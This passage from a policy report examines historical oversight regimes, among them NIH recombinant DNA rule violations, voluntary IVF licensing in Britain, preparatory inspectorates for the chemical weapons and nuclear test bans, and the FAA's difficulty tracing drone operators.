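Compliance inside the laboratory depended on the people working there. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 reported that among the young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". NIH was also an awkward enforcer because its main job was to promote research. In June 1980 Fredrickson told the RAC that NIH was not a regulator and should avoid becoming one.

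### How violations came to light

In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, which worked better than the older ones. Researchers could not use it until the NIH director had also certified it. Someone at the meeting phoned the news to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where it spread between laboratories. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, took "approved" to mean that he could start using it. By early March he had copied the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

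Ullrich had learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his department had talked to NIH's deputy director, and then repeated the work with an older plasmid. The university announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt, which became public only when *Science* reported it in September. NIH took no further action. According to Cook-Deegan, the competing laboratories raced hour by hour while the RAC met every three months, and the NIH office admitted that it was "desperately understaffed". The forbidden plasmid proved safer than the permitted one. Cook-Deegan reports that a later patent case revealed facts that the UCSF and NIH investigations had missed.

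Martin Cline's violation was deliberate. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. UCLA's ethics board had been reviewing his plans for over a year when, in July 1980, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He told both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, then used it. UCLA's board rejected his proposal the day after the Italian treatment.

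Rumours spread among blood specialists. An ethicist at NIH phoned Cline, who denied the rumours, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. NIH investigated and found that he had broken the recombinant DNA guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to any new application for NIH money.

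Cline's penalties were serious, but no inspector had discovered his violation or the one at UCSF. A reporter made the UCSF breach public, and gossip among scientists exposed Cline's. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found through a freedom of information request that an agreement was missing for Charles Thomas's work at Harvard, though investigators concluded that his experiments had followed the rules. In another case, in 1980, the scientist's own graduate students seem to have raised the alarm. The Office of Technology Assessment counted three known violations, none of them dangerous. It could not tell whether the number was low because researchers obeyed the rules or because nobody was finding the breaches.

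### Cambridge, Britain and Congress

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. Some local governments tried to fill the gap, and the best-known attempt was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the summer of 1976 the city council halted the research for several months and appointed a review board, whose members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead under the guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted these recommendations in an ordinance in February 1977.

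Cambridge gave the guidelines the force of law, and New York State, Maryland and several towns did something similar. Researchers feared that every town would write its own rules. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, friction with the city was one reason Harvard wanted federal control.

In Britain the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which advised laboratories on containment and worked alongside the state's safety inspectors. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, these inspectors could enter university laboratories and also private ones, to which NIH never had legal access. Fredrickson observed that the Americans wrote a long code, whereas the British began with minimum rules and let them develop case by case, as judges do with common law. The British approach needed fewer formal revisions.

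Congress considered giving the American guidelines legal force. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that existing laws did not clearly cover all the research and recommended a new law. Members introduced 16 bills that year, and more than 100 witnesses testified. Two of the main bills got through committee, but none reached the floor of either house, according to Judith Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

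Cook-Deegan gives several reasons for this failure. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills, and more of them came to think the danger was small. The first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits, and the RAC admitted more members who were not scientists. He also thinks Congress might have passed a stricter and less flexible law if news of the UCSF breach had come out in the spring of 1977 instead of the autumn.

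In May 1979 NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) voted for compulsory rules for companies, by nine votes to six with six abstentions, but the health secretary, Joseph Califano, preferred voluntary compliance. From January 1980 NIH let companies register their experiments voluntarily, and the RAC would review plans to grow engineered organisms in batches of more than ten litres. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called the arrangement "the worst of all possible worlds" because the RAC was endorsing projects it had no authority over.

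The RAC also had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. Some early approvals had allowed NIH to inspect the factory, and it did so at least once. In September 1980 the RAC changed the procedure so that the company's own committee would judge whether the factory met the standard. RAC members could still visit, but only to gather information, and NIH could not penalise a company that ignored the rules.

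### The rules loosen

According to Fredrickson, the guidelines needed revising within six months of publication. In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA would not make it cause disease. But the 1976 text contained no procedure for changing it, and NIH took until December 1978 to issue a new version. Lawyers, environmental groups and a new health secretary all had views on the draft. The new version included an amendment procedure, and NIH then amended it about every three months. The main steps below come from Judith Johnson, Talbot and the Office of Technology Assessment.

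| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | The local committee and NIH review every permitted experiment before it starts |
| December 1978 | NIH lowers many containment levels, exempts some experiments and stops reviewing most others in advance |
| January 1980 | Most researchers using *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, need only notify their local committee |
| November 1980 | NIH stops registering or reviewing about 97% of permitted experiments, and about 85% can run at the lowest containment levels |
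| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with *E. coli* K-12 |
| April 1982 | The rules stay compulsory for institutions with NIH money, but only certain experiments need review in advance |

In 1981 the scientists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. Baltimore had helped to organise Asilomar. The RAC instead voted 17 to 3 for the version that took effect in April 1982.

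NIH had some evidence for relaxing the rules. It had funded experiments to assess the risks, and scientists had by then produced millions of bacterial colonies carrying foreign genes. Talbot wrote in 1983 that more than ten years of work had shown no actual hazard. However, the revisions that relaxed the rules also made it harder for NIH to detect a hazard. Until November 1980, institutions had to file a document with NIH for each of the potentially riskiest experiments, which NIH staff could use to look for mistakes and compare local committees. When NIH abolished the requirement, central monitoring almost disappeared, just as companies were preparing to manufacture.

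### From insulin to open fields

The first commercial product was a medicine, so it came under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already had legal authority, staff and methods. The FDA had regulated insulin from pigs and cattle for decades. It did not need a new law to test the human version that the drug company Eli Lilly was making in bacteria, with a gene from the biotechnology company Genentech. The agency decided to require a full application for any drug made with recombinant DNA, even one identical to an approved drug. It would otherwise apply its usual standards of chemistry and clinical testing, with some changes to the quality controls.

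Irving Johnson, who ran research at Lilly, recalled that the company began work on insulin before any federal guidelines for large-scale production existed. The RAC reviewed Lilly's plans to scale up while the FDA prepared. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after Lilly applied, which was unusually quick. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Fredrickson was pleased the RAC had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

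Open-air use was harder to oversee because no agency clearly had the job. Companies wanted to release engineered microbes to clean up pollution or protect crops, but NIH's restrictions did not bind companies without NIH money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was unsure whether living organisms counted as "chemical substances" under the law on toxic chemicals. In December 1977 its administrator told a senator that Congress had probably not meant to include all living things, and two weeks later the agency published a notice that left open the possibility of including microbes.

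In June 1986 the government published a framework that divided the work among the FDA, the EPA, the Department of Agriculture and the workplace safety agency, mostly under existing laws. It expected the local biosafety committees to help. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) surveyed all 312 registered committees and received 261 replies. Only 13 committees had reviewed a proposal for outdoor release, and only one had an ecologist as a member. At public institutions, 76% of the chairs had not reviewed the new framework.

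In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, put genetically altered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus to see whether they would stop Dutch elm disease. An EPA official had told him he needed approval first. His university had set up a biosafety committee only six months earlier, although its scientists had used recombinant DNA for years, and the chairman did not know about the experiment. Strobel called it civil disobedience, then apologised and destroyed the trees. The university reprimanded him, and the EPA required committee review and a co-sponsor for his future applications. An EPA official conceded this was mild but said nothing else could be done.

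### Gene therapy and the end of the RAC's review

In the 1980s the RAC took on human gene therapy, partly because of what Cline had done. It first published more than 100 questions that researchers had to answer, then reviewed trials one by one in open meetings. By December 1996 it had considered 149. The FDA was reviewing the same trials in private, and NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC because it duplicated the FDA's work. After protests, NIH kept a smaller committee but gave up its own power to approve trials, a change made in the notice *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997).

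In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), investigators then found several failings in oversight. When NIH asked other researchers using similar viruses to check their records, they sent in hundreds of reports of serious adverse events, most of which the rules had required them to submit earlier. NIH had no routine way of discovering that reports were missing. The FDA announced a new trial monitoring plan in 2000, and NIH and the FDA opened a public database in 2004. In 2019 NIH ended the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's review of individual trials and gave the committee a wider advisory job under a new name.

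### Was the hazard simply low?

Walters thinks the early years went well because of how people prepared. Most research funding was federal, so researchers had a reason to obey. The RAC met in public, and its membership grew broader. Fredrickson, who estimated that he spent half his time on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978, supported the committee without trying to control it. Walters thinks the caution delayed research by two or three years at most and was reasonable given what people knew in 1975. Laboratory workers did catch diseases from the microbes they studied, and nobody could say whether the new organisms would be worse.

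When its first rules proved too cautious, NIH could loosen them without asking Congress to repeal a law. Some delays still set American researchers back, and European groups got a head start of about a year on hepatitis B while the American rules prohibited cloning the virus. But a statute passed in 1977 would probably have been much harder to loosen. The RAC also gave the FDA time to prepare for manufacturing.

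The evidence that oversight kept people safe is much weaker. The GAO's auditors considered the laboratories' safety record exemplary but warned that it did not necessarily reflect how well the committees worked, because many scientists thought the technique itself carried little risk. Among the committee chairs they surveyed, 35% at public institutions and 26% at companies thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing review was going on without their knowledge. Only about half the companies using recombinant DNA had registered a committee.

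If the early fears had been right, some of those unreported experiments could have hurt people. Weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory would have given some protection even where nobody was watching, but the rest of the system depended on researchers reporting themselves or each other. Low hazard therefore explains the absence of accidents better than preparation does, though preparation explains why the rules were fairly easy to relax. Gene therapy was a harder test of self-reporting because the treatment itself could kill a patient, and self-reporting failed there.

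## Can inspectors be trained before they have legal powers?

Some inspectorates have started work with even less power than NIH, which could withhold grants from scientists who broke its guidelines. In Britain, doctors and scientists licensed fertility clinics for six years before anyone had the legal power to do so. An international commission trained inspectors for a ban on chemical weapons while many governments were still deciding whether to join the ban. Another commission, in Vienna, has spent about thirty years preparing to enforce a ban on nuclear tests that has never taken effect.

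### Licences for fertility clinics

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what limits the new techniques needed. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license infertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on research on live embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation.

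The medical establishment accepted this, but many others did not. According to *How did we get here*, a history by the British fertility charity Progress Educational Trust, the Royal Society and the Church of England welcomed the report, while the Catholic Church, pro-life groups and many politicians opposed it. Some people wanted a moratorium on embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped such research, but the bill later ran out of parliamentary time. Doctors and embryologists therefore had a strong reason to show that somebody was supervising their work.

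In March 1985 the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. AIM25's archive catalogue describes it as an interim measure (*Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists*). Its chairman was Dame Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London. A minister told Parliament that the Council would fund it from its existing grant and that the cost would probably be modest (Hansard, 1985). It cost £82,000 in the first year and an estimated £79,000 in the second (Hansard, 1986).

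The Authority's procedure was much like that of a statutory licensing body. Clinics and research teams applied with supporting documents, and the Authority visited clinics and wrote reports. In its annual report, it named the centres it had approved. The applications and visit reports from 1985 and 1986 survive among the papers described in AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*.

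A clinic that refused to take part broke no law. The Authority could withhold or withdraw its approval and leave the clinic off the published list, but the clinic could carry on treating patients. The founders had some influence, since the Council paid for research and a doctor might not want to fall out with the College. This probably mattered more to a university team than to a private clinic whose patients paid their own bills. The Authority's independence was also clearly weak, because the College's members ran the clinics and the Council funded research of the kind the Authority was licensing.

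Ministers nevertheless came to rely on the Authority. In December 1989 an MP asked which establishments in the country offered IVF or did research into it, and the health minister, Virginia Bottomley, referred him to the annual report of the Authority, by then called the Interim Licensing Authority (Hansard, 1989). The report listed approved clinics, so any clinic working without approval would have been missing from it. This is the same problem of undeclared activity as in Iraq, in a much milder setting.

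The government published its plans in 1987, after a consultation, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing in August 1991, seven years after Warnock recommended such a body. The voluntary scheme may have contributed to the delay by making legislation look less urgent, although embryo research was divisive enough to slow any government.

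The HFEA was a new organisation, with members appointed by ministers. The Act required it to write its own code of practice, which replaced the voluntary guidelines, and every clinic needed a new licence. The HFEA mainly inherited the routine of application, visit and decision, along with a set of clinics that had already been through it. Warnock's 14-day limit, which the voluntary body had applied by agreement, became law. Keeping or using an embryo without a licence became a crime carrying up to two years in prison. The HFEA's *IVF regulation* describes the earlier years as an interim period in which the responsibility was delegated to its predecessor, though no Act had delegated anything.

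### Chemical weapons inspectors and a treaty without a date

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires countries to destroy the ones they have. Governments began signing it in Paris in January 1993. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, and nobody knew when that would be. Inspectors would then have six months to make a first visit to every declared weapons-related site.

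If the organisers hired inspectors too early, they would be paying them to wait, perhaps for years, but if they waited until the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force, they would miss its first deadlines. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the permanent body that the treaty would create. The Commission's *Final Report* (1997) describes how it split the work into two phases. In the first, a staff of up to 123 wrote procedures and bought equipment. The second, which added 106 posts and the training of inspectors, would start with the 65th ratification, and the Commission would then have exactly 180 days before the treaty took effect.

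The OPCW's Preparatory Commission had planned for the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention to come as early as July 1994. Hungary provided it on 31 October 1996, which set the OPCW's starting date at 29 April 1997.

The Commission used the wait to prepare training rules, terms of appointment and equipment. In 1994 it adopted rules for certifying training courses run by member states, which the OPCW later took over unchanged in its *Guidelines for the Certification of Training Courses Offered by Member States* (1997). According to the OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission*, officials were discussing a draft letter of appointment for trainee inspectors in June 1995 and approved it, with a secrecy agreement, in January 1996. A laboratory and equipment store opened near The Hague in September 1996. By April 1997 the Commission had bought about 15,000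 items of equipment, and trainees were using three-quarters of them.

The first phase of this work cost 115.5 million guilders over more than four years, and the second had a budget of 30.4 million. Every decision needed consensus among as many as 162 member states, and some decisions were never made. The Commission finished without agreeing on the final list of equipment that inspectors could take on site.

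Training began on 12 January 1997, ten weeks after Hungary's ratification, with 148 candidates. Only a few knew anything about chemical weapons or how to make them. The OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), which looks back on the first courses, says the organisers had to rely heavily on the few countries that had experience of chemical weapons, and on others that had programmes to protect their soldiers from them. The trainees worked in 14 countries, including Russia, India, China and Britain. The course ended with a practice inspection at a real site, and seven countries offered places for these inspections: China, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Japan, Romania and Slovakia.

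According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 135 of the 148 candidates finished training. The OPCW hired 111 of them when the treaty took effect in 1997, because their countries had ratified it. The other 24 came from countries that had not, and the OPCW hired 14 of them later that year. The remaining ten were qualified but still not working for the organisation at the end of the year.

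According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997), the first real inspection began on 1 June 1997 at an American plant that was already destroying weapons. This was 33 days after the treaty took effect and less than two weeks after the course ended. The Federation of American Scientists (1997) gives the date as 4 June. By the end of the year, inspectors had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries and watched the United States destroy 735 tonnes of nerve agent and chemical components, about 2% of its declared stock. José Bustani, the first Director-General, called the six-month deadline extremely onerous and said the inspectors had largely met it. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that by mid-February 1998 inspectors had visited every declared weapons-related site in the original member countries.

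Without the preparation, the OPCW could not have come close to this. Recruits who started training on the day the treaty took effect would have finished around early September, leaving less than two of the six months for the first round of visits.

Some of the preparation proved wrong. For planning purposes, the Commission had assumed that three countries would declare chemical weapons: Russia, the United States and one other. By December 1997, eight had declared either weapons or past production, and Russia had not yet joined. The staff had meant to store and process countries' declarations electronically, but a security audit found problems with the system, so they worked long hours handling everything on paper.

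Governments were less ready than the inspectors, and training inspectors early could not fix that. A country had 30 days to send its first declaration, which inspectors use to decide where to go, and only 31 of the 87 original members met the deadline. At the end of 1997, 32 of the 105 members had still sent nothing. Many members also paid late. In the summer of 1997 the OPCW had to put off hiring staff and buying equipment, and it ended the year with 36 million guilders of its 89 million budget unspent. More than half of that surplus came from the inspectorate. Forty-seven members had paid nothing towards that year's budget.

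The Commission began training inspectors before its treaty took effect, but armies had used the weapons since the First World War. That made its job easier in one respect, because there were already people who could teach the inspectors.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its drafters made it much harder to bring into force than the chemical weapons treaty. It must be ratified by 44 particular countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, while the chemical weapons treaty needed any 65. Of the nine still missing, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

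The treaty's Preparatory Commission, in Vienna, has built most of the monitoring system anyway. The design calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and the large majority are working. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground. Other stations detect sound waves in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or airborne radioactive particles and gases. Analysts in Vienna process the data and pass it to member states.

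North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and the system's seismic stations detected all of them. More than 20 stations detected the first, a small one, in October 2006, when the network was only a little over half built. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The later tests were in 2009, 2013, 2016 (two tests) and 2017, and more than 100 stations recorded the last and largest.

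Seismic records can show where an event happened and whether it looked like an explosion or an earthquake, but a large enough conventional explosion would produce much the same signal as a nuclear one. Xenon is evidence of a nuclear reaction, but it can be hard to detect. After the 2009 test the stations found none, probably because the rock had kept the gas in, and after the 2013 test it took about 55 days for a station in Japan to detect any. Few people doubted that North Korea had tested a bomb in 2009, since its government had announced it, but a test would be harder to prove if the country denied it.

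The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections to investigate suspected nuclear tests. If 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council agree, a team of up to 40 inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive traces, aftershocks and signs of digging. These inspections can't happen until the treaty is in force, because until then there is no Executive Council and no country has a duty to admit inspectors.

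The Commission can therefore only rehearse inspections. In 2008 it held a large exercise at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a former Soviet test site. In 2014 it took about 150 tonnes of equipment to Jordan and spent around five weeks near the Dead Sea searching for evidence of an imaginary test, with people playing the suspected government. These exercises are a good test of whether the instruments work in a desert and whether forty specialists can organise a search, but a poor guide to how a real government with something to hide would behave, because the hosts invited the inspectors and the organisers wrote the script.

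The network works without a treaty in force because its equipment can stand outside the suspect's country. A seismometer in Norway or Australia can detect an explosion in North Korea without North Korea's permission. The Commission needed consent only from the countries that host the stations, and they had no reason to refuse. Inspectors have to cross the suspect's border, so inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force.

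### What early training depends on

The strongest argument for building capacity before authority is that the most expensive step, hiring inspectors, can come last. Between 1993 and 1996 the chemical weapons Commission spent its money on procedures, equipment and a modest staff, and it hired inspectors only once it knew when the treaty would take effect. This worked because the treaty included a fixed delay of 180 days and the Commission had agreed years in advance what would happen when that delay began. A national government could write a similar delay into law, provided it funded training during that time. British clinics and officials had some months between the 1990 Act and the start of licensing, but the voluntary body had already given them most of their practice.

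Inspection without legal powers also depends on the willingness of those being inspected. The clinics faced a possible ban on their research, and most expected a statutory licence to follow. Countries that offered factories and depots for practice inspections had signed the treaty and were going to be inspected under it anyway, so an early visit was an easy way to learn what a real one would involve. Other industries that accepted voluntary oversight, such as the American investment banks that agreed to supervision before 2008, have not always expected compulsory oversight to follow. It is unclear whether the AI companies that now let governments test their models expect it.

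Volunteers are useful for training inspectors, but they are a biased sample. An inspector who has seen only clinics that asked for a licence may never have seen a falsified record, and the practice inspections for the chemical weapons treaty took place at sites that governments had chosen to show. The treaty lets one member demand a short-notice search of a suspicious site in another, called a challenge inspection, but the OPCW made none in 1997, even with its legal powers. A voluntary body cannot demand anything comparable. Leaving a clinic off a published list may be enough if the clinic depends on its reputation with other doctors, but that kind of publicity would not work against a government hiding a weapons programme.

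Trained people are also hard to keep. The test ban Commission has no standing corps of inspectors. It trains specialists from member states, who return to their ordinary jobs between courses and exercises, and its own professional staff normally have to leave after seven years. It has therefore had to replace most of its experts several times since 1997. The Commission costs its members well over $100 million a year, most of which goes to the monitoring network and headquarters.

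The OPCW also limits how long its staff can stay, but the consequences were much milder. By 2004 it needed about 40 new inspectors and had little money to train them. It put the first 20 through a seven-week course, well under half the length of the original one, taught almost entirely by its own staff. The course left out most of the hands-on practice in member countries and, temporarily, the detailed training for challenge inspections and for investigating the use of chemical weapons. The organisers accepted this because they could put each newcomer on a team with highly experienced inspectors, which had not been possible in 1997. In Vienna, newcomers can learn from veterans of the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but nobody there has carried out an inspection under the treaty.

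## Why did drone inspectors fall behind the drones?

Chemical weapons inspectors were trained before they had legal powers, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the opposite problem with drones. It already had broad legal authority, although Congress limited what it could require of hobbyists, as it has also done for commercial spaceflight companies. Its thousands of inspectors, however, had trained on aircraft with a pilot on board. For about a decade, an inspector who heard of a dangerous drone flight often had no way to find out who had been flying.

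### Exemptions, registration and the 2016 rule

In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to bring drones safely into the national airspace. The agency opened an office for the job that year, but it had no rules for commercial drone flights and allowed very few. From September 2014 it exempted companies from the ordinary aviation rules one at a time, after a review that could take 215 days, and applications piled up. In 2015 the FAA began using contractors and a template, and monthly approvals rose from 34 in March to 314 in May. By the summer of 2016 more than 5,500 commercial operators had permission to fly.

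Registration began on 21 December 2015 for drones weighing 250 grams to 25 kilograms, and within a year the FAA had received more than 500,000 registrations. A hobbyist registered once for all his drones, whereas a company had to register each one. The 2012 law had shielded many model aircraft flyers from new rules, so a federal court struck down the registration requirement for hobbyists in May 2017. Congress restored it that December.

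The small-drone rule, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. It let people who had passed a knowledge test fly small drones commercially without an exemption if they kept the drone in sight, flew by day and stayed below 400 feet (about 120 metres). Anyone who wanted to exceed these limits could apply for a waiver.

### What the auditors found in 2016

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, audited the FAA's drone oversight from October 2015 to October 2016. It found, in *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), that the agency mostly reacted to incidents after someone had reported them. The auditors interviewed inspectors from four of the FAA's 77 district offices, choosing ones where drones were especially common.

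As of April 2016, the FAA had no instructor-led course on drones. It offered two online courses, both out of date, and had last revised the newer one in January 2014, eight months before it began granting exemptions. The FAA had named one or two inspectors in each district office as contacts for drone questions, and they joined a weekly conference call with headquarters. Inspectors at three of the four offices complained that they could not get direct answers. The minutes of the calls show uncertainty about basic matters, such as when an operator could fly close to an airport.

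The field offices also did not know where drones were flying. An exemption let its holder fly almost anywhere in the country below 400 feet, away from airports, and the office that granted it kept only a mailing address, often that of the lawyer who had filed the application. The auditors found one operator who had flown at 12 places in six states within a month. Only film-makers routinely had to tell the local office their plans, and the office did not have to approve or reject them.

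The FAA already had some of the information its inspectors lacked. Exemption holders had to file monthly reports of their flights, but these went to the air traffic branch, which passed them to the inspectors' branch only on request. For four months, one operator's reports showed that he was flying at night and without a registration number, both of which violated the conditions of his exemption. Nobody acted until a regional inspector, following up a complaint, asked to see the reports.

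By April 2016 the FAA had begun 30 enforcement actions over drones, collected $22,805 in penalties, and sent at least 625 letters to educate operators. One operator, whom police found flying a mile from a major airport, received a warning letter after telling the local office that he hadn't read his exemption.

The FAA accepted all six of the audit's recommendations and replied that it had already carried out four by training staff in every district office between June and August 2016, updating its online course and issuing new guidance. It also said that its existing plan for overseeing crewed aircraft would work for drones. The DOT Office of Inspector General kept the four recommendations open because the FAA had not explained how it would choose which operators to inspect. Some FAA officials had compared drones to small private planes, but those planes use known airports, usually show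 up on radar and get an annual inspection from people the FAA authorises, a form of the delegation it also uses with Boeing.

### Nobody to trace

An FAA inspector has to identify the operator before notifying anyone, working out what happened or deciding on a penalty. This is easier with a crewed aircraft, which generally needs a runway, follows an approved route and has a certified pilot. A small drone can take off from a garden, seldom appears on radar and may be back in the owner's car before anyone arrives.

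The 2016 rule limited how high and how far operators could fly. An inspector could compare any flight with those limits but could not learn whose flight it was. The registration number was on the aircraft, where nobody could read it from a cockpit, so it helped only if somebody recovered the drone. Even then, the inspector could not look the number up. To protect owners' privacy, the FAA opened the database only to its Law Enforcement Assistance Program agents, who work with the police. In 2019 the whole country had about 15 of these agents.

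Reports of drones rarely turned into cases. The FAA received 238 reported sightings in 2014 and more than 1,100 in 2015. The inspector general's staff analysed 1,411 reports and found that in 71% the drone was reportedly at or above the 400-foot limit. In 4%, the pilot of a crewed aircraft took evasive action or declared a near miss. But nobody had checked the reports. According to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*, the FAA had more than 6,000 reports by 2018, and its officials could not confirm that a small drone was involved in most of them.

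GAO, Congress's audit office, studied the problem from the inspectors' side in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). It picked 11 of the 78 district offices, including those that had taken the most action on drones and some that had taken the least, in both urban and rural areas. In each district it interviewed inspectors, the agent who covered the area and one police agency. GAO acknowledged that the sample was too small and too deliberately chosen to represent the whole country.

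Inspectors at ten of the 11 offices thought their drone training was insufficient. All inspectors had to take one online course on the 2016 rule. The FAA had a course on investigating helicopter incidents but no training on investigating drone incidents. Some of the best evidence came from videos that operators had posted online, but two inspectors said they had no clear guidance on how to obtain the videos or whether they would support a case. FAA officials told GAO that the existing training was enough.

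The inspectors relied mainly on the police, who could reach an operator while the drone was still in the air. But officers at nine of the 11 police agencies did not always know what to do or what to tell the FAA, and two agencies had received no FAA guidance. The country has roughly 20,000 police agencies, and some of the FAA's agents each covered five or more states.

The FAA also kept poor records. Its database tracked how inspectors spent their time but had no field for drones, so staff had to search by keyword for drone work. From October 2015 to October 2018, inspectors logged about 5,500 drone entries and completed about 570 compliance and enforcement actions, most of them educational. Only 51 of these were civil penalties, ranging from $250 to $55,000. In that period, 47 of the 78 offices took five or fewer compliance actions each.

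The busiest office took 59, more than double the next. Its managers had decided several years earlier to make drones a priority and had built relationships with local police. It may also have had more drones to deal with, but it worked under the same rules as the other offices and had the same difficulty tracing operators. So some of the shortfall elsewhere probably came from training and priorities, which the FAA could have changed without new technology.

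GAO made three recommendations, on training, police and data, and closed all of them as implemented in 2020. The FAA had improved its weekly webinars and begun polling inspectors on what they had learned. It had set targets for contacting police departments, including the ten largest and at least 20 others. It had started using data from enforcement and site visits, and required district offices to make targeted checks on drones in 2020 and 2021. These steps were evidence that the FAA was doing more, but they did not show whether inspectors were catching more unsafe flights.

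### A number plate for drones

Remote identification, or Remote ID, is the FAA's attempt to make drones traceable. The agency calls it a digital licence plate. The drone broadcasts an identifier by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, along with its position, height and speed. Built-in equipment also broadcasts the operator's location, while an add-on module for an older drone broadcasts the takeoff location instead.

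An FAA advisory committee reported on remote identification of drones in September 2017. The agency proposed a rule in December 2019 and issued the final version in January 2021. Manufacturers had to comply from September 2022 and operators from September 2023, but the FAA held off on full enforcement until 16 March 2024. By then Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, had been in effect for more than seven years.

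The proposal would also have made drones send the data over a network such as the mobile phone system, so that anyone with an internet connection could follow the drones. The FAA dropped that part after finding difficulties it had not anticipated. As a result, somebody with a receiver has to be near the drone to pick up its signal. When researchers working for the FAA put receivers near airports to study drone traffic, the short range and restricted access to large airports limited what they could collect, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*.

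An identifier is also of little use to police who can't find out who owns the drone. GAO's *Drones* (2024) draws on interviews with 23 police and drone industry groups. The local and state police among them knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on how to use it. An officer who picked up a signal had to send the number to one of the FAA's agents and usually waited up to 48 hours for the owner's name. The FAA had 25 of these agents in January 2024. All seven police agencies that discussed the wait with GAO thought it would significantly delay their response. In July 2019 the FAA planned to give its own inspectors access to the registration database, and in 2024 it was still arranging this.

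The 2024 study also found that the FAA was building an interface to the database while the Department of Homeland Security developed an app to connect to it. Neither had a plan or timetable, and the FAA could not start testing because there was no app. In January 2026 the FAA gave GAO documents for a finished interface called DiSCVR, which lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, compliance and flight permissions. Homeland Security staff can use it under an agreement between the two agencies. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. GAO's recommendation about the Homeland Security app is still open, and in January 2026 GAO was waiting for the department to answer its questions.

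GAO has closed its recommendation on helping local police. The FAA's evidence was a March 2026 briefing at a conference in Virginia, where staff demonstrated an app that shows registration data for drones flying nearby. That is weak evidence that most of the country's police now know how to use the app.

Remote ID also cannot identify a drone that does not broadcast. This is another case of the problem of undeclared activity, although the absence of a signal can be a clue. Justice Department officials told GAO that the signals might help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that someone may be flying for a criminal purpose.

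The European Union's 2019 drone regulations covered both flying and identification. They sorted flights by risk, made most operators register with a national authority and required most new types of drone to broadcast an identifier. The flying rules took effect at the end of 2020, but the general deadline for Remote ID came three years later, in January 2024. European inspectors therefore faced a gap too, though a shorter one than the Americans did.

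### Counting drones, sightings and inspectors

The table below sets the growth in drones beside the FAA's capacity to oversee them.

| Date | Drones | Reported sightings | Inspectors and training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No registration scheme | 238 in the year | Online courses only | DOT Office of Inspector General |
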